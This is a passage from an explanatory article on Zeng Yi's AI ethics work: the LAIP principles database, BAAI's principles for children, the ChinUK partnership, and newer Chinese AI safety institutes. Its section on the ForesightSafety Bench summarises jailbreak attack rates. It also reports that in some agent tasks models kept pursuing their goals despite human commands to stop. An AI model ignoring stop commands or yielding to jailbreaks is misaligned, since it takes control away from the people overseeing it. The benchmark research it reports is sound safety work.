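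The best independent use of LAIP comes from Brazil. In *Worldwide AI Ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) reviewed 200 guidelines from 37 countries. They started with two public collections, LAIP, which then held 90 documents, and an inventory of 167 from the organisation AlgorithmWatch. They removed duplicates, searched the web for more, and did their own analysis. They used LAIP's list of documents but not its coverage scores. It isn't clear how many of the final 200 they would have missed without LAIP.

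Jobin and colleagues cited the 2018 LAIP paper only as an earlier survey. But they wrote that no unified database of AI ethics guidelines existed, and built their sample from other link collections, Google searches and reference lists. None of their 84 documents came from a Chinese issuer. A database kept in Beijing would probably have been most useful for finding Chinese documents, since TechNode had complained that few people outside China knew of Baidu's and Tencent's statements on AI ethics. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute included the LAIP paper in an overview of such surveys.

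In *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, a dissertation from the Philippines, Du (2025) also gives LAIP's size as over 100 initiatives. But the dissertation is an unreliable source on what LAIP contains. Du worked directly from laws and guidelines, once misnamed the project the "Landscape of AI Principles", and credited it with finding eight common themes that match those Corrêa and colleagues attribute to a different review, by Fjeld and colleagues.

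### Other online tools

The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Projects* page lists LAIP alongside several related tools, all under the name of Zeng's CASIA centre. AI Governance Online is a service for AI developers, who assess a project or product for technical, ethical and social risks and receive an automated report with relevant cases and suggestions. The AI4SDGs Think Tank is a public repository of AI projects that help or hinder the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, with a rating for each project. According to Zeng's 2020 slides, a UN under-secretary-general, Fabrizio Hochschild, took part in its launch. No usage figures are available for either tool.

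One smaller project from that year does seem connected to BAAI, because the download address for its report is on BAAI's website. Zeng's slides describe it as a survey of 1,137 people, from every province of China and ten other countries, about private information during the Covid-19 pandemic. Respondents did not think the emergency justified ignoring privacy, though they were more willing to allow access to data such as face images when there were serious security concerns.

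### The principles for children

BAAI's role is much clearer in the group's next set of principles, *Artificial Intelligence for Children: Beijing Principles*. According to Younas and Babadjanova's *Beijing Consensus of Artificial Intelligence for Children*, BAAI released them on 14 September 2020 together with universities, companies and an industry alliance. (Foreign Policy News' *Artificial Intelligence for children* gives the same date, but its wording is so similar that it hardly counts as a second source.) BAAI hosted the text on its website, and Zeng explained it as director of BAAI's ethics centre, which by then had its newer name. After the Beijing AI Principles, these principles have the best claim to be the centre's own work.

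Zeng wanted separate principles for children because online courses, games and other software were exposing them to more AI, they are less able to judge its benefits and risks, and many products handled data protection and permissions poorly. He also thought that general principles left plenty of room for more specific ones aimed at particular fields and groups of people. The Beijing AI Principles had called for this kind of follow-up, and the principles for children are the group's clearest example of it.

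The document has nineteen clauses in four groups. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Artificial Intelligence for Children* reproduces them in English. Four clauses set out the values of dignity, growth, fairness and putting children first. Five cover the rights to safety, health, privacy, education and the expression of the child's own will. Six cover the responsibilities of those who make and use AI for children, and the last four cover governance. According to a note, the values and rights draw partly on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

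The text differs most clearly from its 2019 predecessor on privacy, because the right to withdraw consent no longer depends on "unexpected circumstances". Under the new text, companies should collect only what is "legal, proper and necessary" and obtain a guardian's informed consent. Children and their carers should be able to refuse, erase data and withdraw consent.

Several other clauses have no close equivalent in the earlier text. Children and carers should be told clearly when they are dealing with a machine or with content that is not real. In 2020 that mostly meant voice assistants, talking toys and doctored video, but the wording also fits today's chatbots. Explanations should suit the child's stage of development. Because AI's effects on children are still poorly understood, products for them should meet higher standards of reliability and safety than other products.

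Developers should also listen to children's opinions and take them seriously. This is an attractive idea, but it can conflict with guardians' consent. Suppose a fifteen-year-old wants to erase a homework app's record of her mistakes, and her father wants to keep it. The privacy clause gives them both rights over the data but doesn't specify whose wish prevails. Elsewhere, the text states that carers can help children use AI while "taking their wishes into account", which tends to favour the father. A rule for products would have to settle such disputes, probably according to the child's age.

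The governance clauses are tougher than anything in the Beijing AI Principles. They call for laws, strict review and long-term studies of AI's effects, and for severe punishment of those who use AI to violate children's rights. BAAI and its partners could not punish anyone themselves, so the call for punishment is effectively a request to the state.

### Fifteen endorsers

BAAI is first on the list of fifteen endorsers. Six are research institutes: three from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (including CASIA), two from Tsinghua University and one from Peking University. The industry alliance that had backed the Beijing AI Principles also signed. The other seven are businesses and education providers, namely Xiaomi, Megvii, the tutoring company TAL, Gaosi Education, Tongxing Academy, Geekbang and the security firm 360.

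This was an advance on 2019, because firms that sell devices and lessons to families had now endorsed rules for those products. But the list includes no children's charity or parents' group, even though, under the principles, children, parents and civil society should take part in governance.

Megvii's signature is the awkward one, given what Zeng's group had written a year earlier about the company's classroom monitoring software. The children's principles don't mention face or emotion recognition. A school and its critics could both cite them, the school to argue that its cameras protect children's safety and the critics to argue that the cameras violate children's dignity.

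Zeng had not softened his view. In his slides two months later, he imagined a pupil whom AI had watched for eighteen years and whom adults then expected to study AI as a profession. He suggested that such children might grow up wanting revenge on the technology, though he also showed that AI might help to detect bullying. An explicit clause against classroom recognition would have been hard for Megvii to sign, but it is unknown whether anyone proposed one.

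### UNICEF's guidance

According to Younas and Babadjanova, Zeng said that nobody had yet developed AI ethics principles for children. That was true only in a narrow sense. UNICEF published a draft of its *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020) in the same month. UNICEF said that it did not want to add another set of principles to the more than 160 in existence, and instead offered nine requirements for governments and businesses. But the requirements cover many of the same topics, including development, fairness, privacy, safety and explanation, and are based on the same UN convention.

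The two texts differ more in how they were developed. UNICEF held five regional workshops with more than 200 experts and officials from 39 countries. It also consulted almost 250 children in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States, and quoted some of them in the guidance. No account of the Beijing text mentions consulting children, even though the text says developers should listen to them.

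UNICEF also offered more practical guidance. Its draft came with a roadmap for policymakers and a planning tool for software teams, and its *Policy Guidance on AI for Children* page invited public comments until 16 October. The Beijing text was published in final form, with an invitation to other organisations to endorse it and help carry it out. Its advantages are that it is short, already had the backing of companies, and is blunter about punishment.

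In *Challenges and opportunities in translating ethical AI principles into practice for children* (2024), Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that little work on AI ethics yet dealt with children's issues, and that even less was known about how to apply the principles to children in practice.

No source connects the Beijing text with China's later rules for minors, and there is no record of an endorser changing a product because of the text. At the 2021 Internet Governance Forum session *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Children*, a speaker described a report on AI for children by a Chinese internet federation, UNICEF and the Communication University of China, and said the team had based its work on UNICEF's guidance.

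## Work with Western institutes and Zeng Yi's later institutions

Zeng's main Western partner was the University of Cambridge, and the Chinese side of the partnership was CASIA, not BAAI. When ChinUK opened in Beijing on 4 November 2019, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price exchanged copies of the agreement with Cheng-Lin Liu, CASIA's vice-president. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, Zeng's ethics centre at CASIA, the guests included BAAI's deputy director, Cao Gang, and people from the science ministry and the British embassy.

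ChinUK mostly produced meetings. Zeng and Price contributed to a 2020 policy dialogue between the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Danit Gal and Adrian Weller, both Cambridge researchers, spoke at a workshop the same year, Gal on AI ethics in Asia and Weller on fairness in machine learning. Price's term as co-director ended in 2021, and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, also of Cambridge, now holds the post. Also in 2021, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Zeng organised a workshop on cross-cultural cooperation in AI and started a series of translations on AI ethics, governance and sustainable development. ChinUK's list of highlights has one line on each of these, with no translated text named and no entry after 2021. All six of its research fellows worked at CASIA, so ChinUK was probably closer to a standing agreement between two groups than to an institute with its own staff.

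### The 2020 paper on mistrust

The only joint publication on the list, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), is also the partnership's most substantial output. It examines why China and the West trust each other so little over AI and what academics could do about it. Zeng was one of its five authors. The CASIA centre's announcement (2020) names BAAI among the institutions behind the paper, presumably because Zeng had a post there.

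ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that people usually underestimate how much misunderstandings, relative to real disagreements over values, undermine trust between the two sides. They still expected deep disagreements to remain, for instance over the relationship between the individual and the state.

The paper's best example is a translation of China's 2017 AI plan. The plan's goal was for China to become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030, but some English versions had "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, then presented this as a Chinese promise to dominate the AI industries. The paper also discussed China's social credit system, which people abroad often thought gave each of 1.4 billion citizens a single score. Scholars who had studied it described a collection of separate schemes, with most scores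 coming from financial institutions. Chinese observers made mistakes too, such as treating the United States as typical of the West and missing how much European privacy law differs.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued that countries can agree on rules even where their values differ. Buddhism and Western philosophy give the individual very different places in the cosmos, but both can support the same norms of human rights. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for people accepting the same rule for different reasons. One critic had warned that such rules may have too little substance to mean much. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a rule with several independent justifications should be stronger than a rule with only one.

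The paper's evidence that Chinese and Western principles overlap included the Beijing AI Principles and the LAIP study, both of which Zeng had led. The paper also conceded that countries may interpret the same principle differently.

Power is a bigger problem for the argument than values. Strong states and large companies may have little reason to cooperate, however well academics in different countries understand each other. One example from the paper is automated targeting, which may give each country a military advantage but make all of them less secure if every country adopts it. This could happen even between governments that understood each other perfectly.

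ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered it with precedents. During the Cold War, arms control experts gave the United States and the Soviet Union a shared understanding of the nuclear problem, and a community of ecological experts helped coordinate national policies on the ozone layer. In 2018, over 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract. But in the first two cases governments already had strong reasons to avoid the harm, and Maven was mostly a dispute between one company and its staff. None of the three shows that better understanding changes the behaviour of a government that expects to gain from a race. The paper left a full treatment of power and political tension to later research, so its case is much stronger for universities than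 for states.

In keeping with that narrower aim, the paper recommended that academics do joint research, translate key documents, alternate conferences between continents, and set up exchanges for young researchers. The 2021 workshop and translation series were a small start, but there is no record of a China-UK exchange programme. About two and a half years after publication, Gabbott called the paper "fairly remarkable" in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* and noted that it had received little attention outside academic circles.

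### Four more institutions

Zeng has founded or directed at least four other organizations in this field. They overlap in time and staff, and nobody has described any of them as the legal successor of BAAI's ethics centre.

The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which CASIA hosts, ran alongside the BAAI centre rather than succeeding it. Its founding date is unknown, but its website was online by May 2020, when the paper with Cambridge directed readers to it. The centre says it plans to link and analyse the world's AI principles, build platforms that help developers avoid risks, and build AI systems with "commonly accepted morality". LAIP falls under the first plan. Its more recent outputs include a September 2024 article, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*, in which Zeng (2024) called for a global framework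 with the United Nations as its main channel and for joint research on catastrophic and existential risks.

Less is known about the Center for Long-term AI. A biography from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls Zeng the center's founding director. The biography mentions an honour he received in September 2023 but not the institute he began to lead a year later, so it was probably written between those dates, when the center already existed. The center's host and formal task are unclear, though its name suggests a focus on long-term risks. It appears mainly as an affiliation on research papers, such as *Jailbreak Antidote* from October 2024, which the newsletter AI Safety in China lists as joint work with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing-AISI. The paper's method adjusts a small part of a language model's internal representations while it runs, to shift the balance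 between safety and usefulness.

Several bureaus of the Beijing city government set up the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) on 3 September 2024, according to the same newsletter. Some English texts call it the "Beijing Prospective Institute". Zeng leads it, and his deputy is Wei Kai of CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. The city's economy and information technology bureau supervises it. Like BAAI, it is a "new type" of research institution. Beijing-AISI names six companies and five research partners, including CAICT, Peking University and Tsinghua, but not BAAI. It says its work includes monitoring risks, evaluating models, developing safeguards and building safe foundation models.

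The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment debuted publicly on 29 March 2025 at the Zhongguancun Forum, as one of seven city laboratories in a new network for AI safety. CASIA leads it, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, and it has more than 50 researchers, according to its *Laboratory Profile*. Zeng is the director. Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* names Liu Chao, a psychology professor there, as deputy director. "Superalignment" means keeping AI that is far more capable than people in line with human values. The laboratory aims to combine outside supervision of such systems with mechanisms inside them.

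### From principles to tests

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the best example of the group's recent work, carries the names of three of these bodies. It presents a set of safety tests covering 94 kinds of risk and applies them to 22 language models. The tests have three tiers. The basic tier covers familiar problems such as privacy, crime, misinformation and hate, along with problems of AI agents, such as gaming a reward or resisting interruption. The second covers robots, scientific research, manipulation of people, the environment and catastrophic risks. The third covers eight sectors, including healthcare and finance.

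A main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get an unsafe response from a model. Tong and colleagues asked for harmful material directly and also used five jailbreak methods, which word or disguise a request to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's Claude models did best overall. Meta's Llama models looked robust against direct requests, but jailbreaks raised their failure rates on the basic tests severalfold or more. Nearly all the models did well on the basic content and sector tests and much worse on those covering autonomy, science, robots, social manipulation and existential risks. In some agent tasks, models kept pursuing their goal despite human commands to stop.

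Tong and colleagues also concluded that strong reasoning often "inevitably" comes at the expense of safety. Their main evidence is that one DeepSeek model tuned for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary version. A comparison of one pair of models shows that this tradeoff can happen, but doesn't establish that it is inevitable.

The 2019 Beijing AI Principles asked developers to keep AI controllable but set no test for it. The benchmark gives an agent a task, interrupts it and records whether it stops, so it can show when a developer has fallen short. The principles also called for research on the risks of superintelligence, and the benchmark now tests for loss of control and self-replication. Its privacy tests check, for example, whether a model exposes, infers or leaks personal data. They leave out the principles' right to withdraw consent, because that right concerns what companies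 do and can't be tested through a model's answers.

Most of the paper's 21 authors came from CASIA. Twenty list Beijing-AISI, 20 list the key laboratory, 18 list Zeng's brain-inspired AI laboratory at CASIA, and seven list Long-term AI. At least for this project, these institutions look like one research group with several names. One author, Enmeng Lu, had worked with Zeng on LAIP in 2018 and on the face recognition paper in 2019. Lu and another author, Zizhe Ruan, were also research fellows of ChinUK. Zeng is the only author known to have worked at the BAAI centre.

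Zeng's older ideas persist in his later work. The key laboratory says it hopes to guide superintelligence towards "harmonious coexistence with humanity", which is close to optimizing symbiosis. Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* (2025) summarises a November 2025 lecture in which he compared people facing a super-AI to ants facing people, and asked whether anyone worried about super-AI had thought of protecting ants. He also said, much as the 2020 paper had argued, that countries should agree on specific solutions, such as technical standards for privacy, instead of pursuing a single model of governance. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with him published in February, is subtitled "Better slow than sorry".

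### BAAI without Zeng

Zeng has most likely left the BAAI centre. Neither the UNIDIR biography, probably from 2023 or 2024, nor the Singapore biography of April 2025 lists a post there. The fullest list of his positions is in *Professor Yi Zeng*, published by RAI UK, a British research programme on responsible AI. It includes more than ten positions in China and at international bodies, but none at BAAI. His slides still carried BAAI's name in November 2020, so he probably gave up the post between 2021 and 2024. No work under the centre's name dated after 2020 has turned up, so the centre is more likely dormant than active.

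BAAI itself has continued its safety work. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, credited it with technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation, and considered it a promising partner for international cooperation. Its annual conference in June 2024 included a panel on AI safety with Chinese and Western speakers. It has also worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But none of these accounts mentions the ethics centre or names a person or team in charge, so it is unclear who now leads BAAI's safety work.

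### Who speaks for China

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and several groups in China then tried to become the Chinese equivalent. Zeng was among the earliest, announcing a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

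The body that emerged was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which held its launch event in Paris in February 2025. Its Chinese name matches the one on Zeng's slide, but he does not appear to run it. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight member institutions, including BAAI and CASIA but not Beijing-AISI. Tsinghua provides CnAISDA's address and telephone number.

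*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes. CnAISDA did not test models itself and seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Beijing-AISI does appear to test Chinese models, but Singer and colleagues described it as a safety institute for the city, so it does not represent China abroad. Zeng is involved in both, since he works at CASIA and Singer and colleagues count him among the notable figures who built CnAISDA.

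Even CnAISDA has limited authority. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, said that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship with the state. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation that China was promoting would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. President Xi Jinping backed such an organisation in late 2025, but AI Safety in China found the organisation's timeline, leadership and structure still unclear.

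### The American listing of BAAI

On 25 March 2025 the US government added BAAI, a member of CnAISDA, to its Entity List, the export blacklist it had used against Megvii in 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accused BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation. It stated that the two had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes, but did not specify which had done what or publish any evidence.

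Exporters now need a licence to send BAAI anything that American export rules cover, including some goods made outside the United States, and officials refuse applications by default. The notice does not mention BAAI's ethics work, and neither CASIA nor Beijing-AISI is among the twelve organisations it added.

BAAI had made no known public comment on Megvii's addition to the Entity List, but it criticised its own. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025) reported that BAAI asked for removal and called AI a shared resource for humanity. The committee in charge can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

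Singer and colleagues thought the listing could make contact with CnAISDA's members harder, although export controls do not forbid academics from talking to each other. The listing is also a difficult case for the 2020 paper. Better information might help clear up the accusation if it is wrong, but if it is right, the two governments understand each other well enough and have a real conflict of interest.

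### A new network with Cambridge

Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh have kept working together. In November 2025 they launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net), which they co-chair. The Alliance of International Science Organizations, a scientific body for the countries of China's Belt and Road programme, sponsors the network. BAAI has no visible role in it, and Zeng took part as a CASIA professor and the head of Beijing-AISI.

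AIR Net's joint statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), asks researchers to explore different approaches to AI, warn of ethical risks early, supply evidence to policymakers, and listen to the public as well as inform it. It is about as general as the Beijing AI Principles and sets no deadlines. The network plans scientific reports and regular meetings on chosen topics.

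AIR Net is much broader than ChinUK. Eight of its 30 expert members are based in or come from other countries, including Brazil, Germany, Kenya, Russia and Turkey. The other 22 are at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong. None of the 30 is at an American university or AI company, although the 2020 paper had singled out mistrust between China and the United States as a problem.
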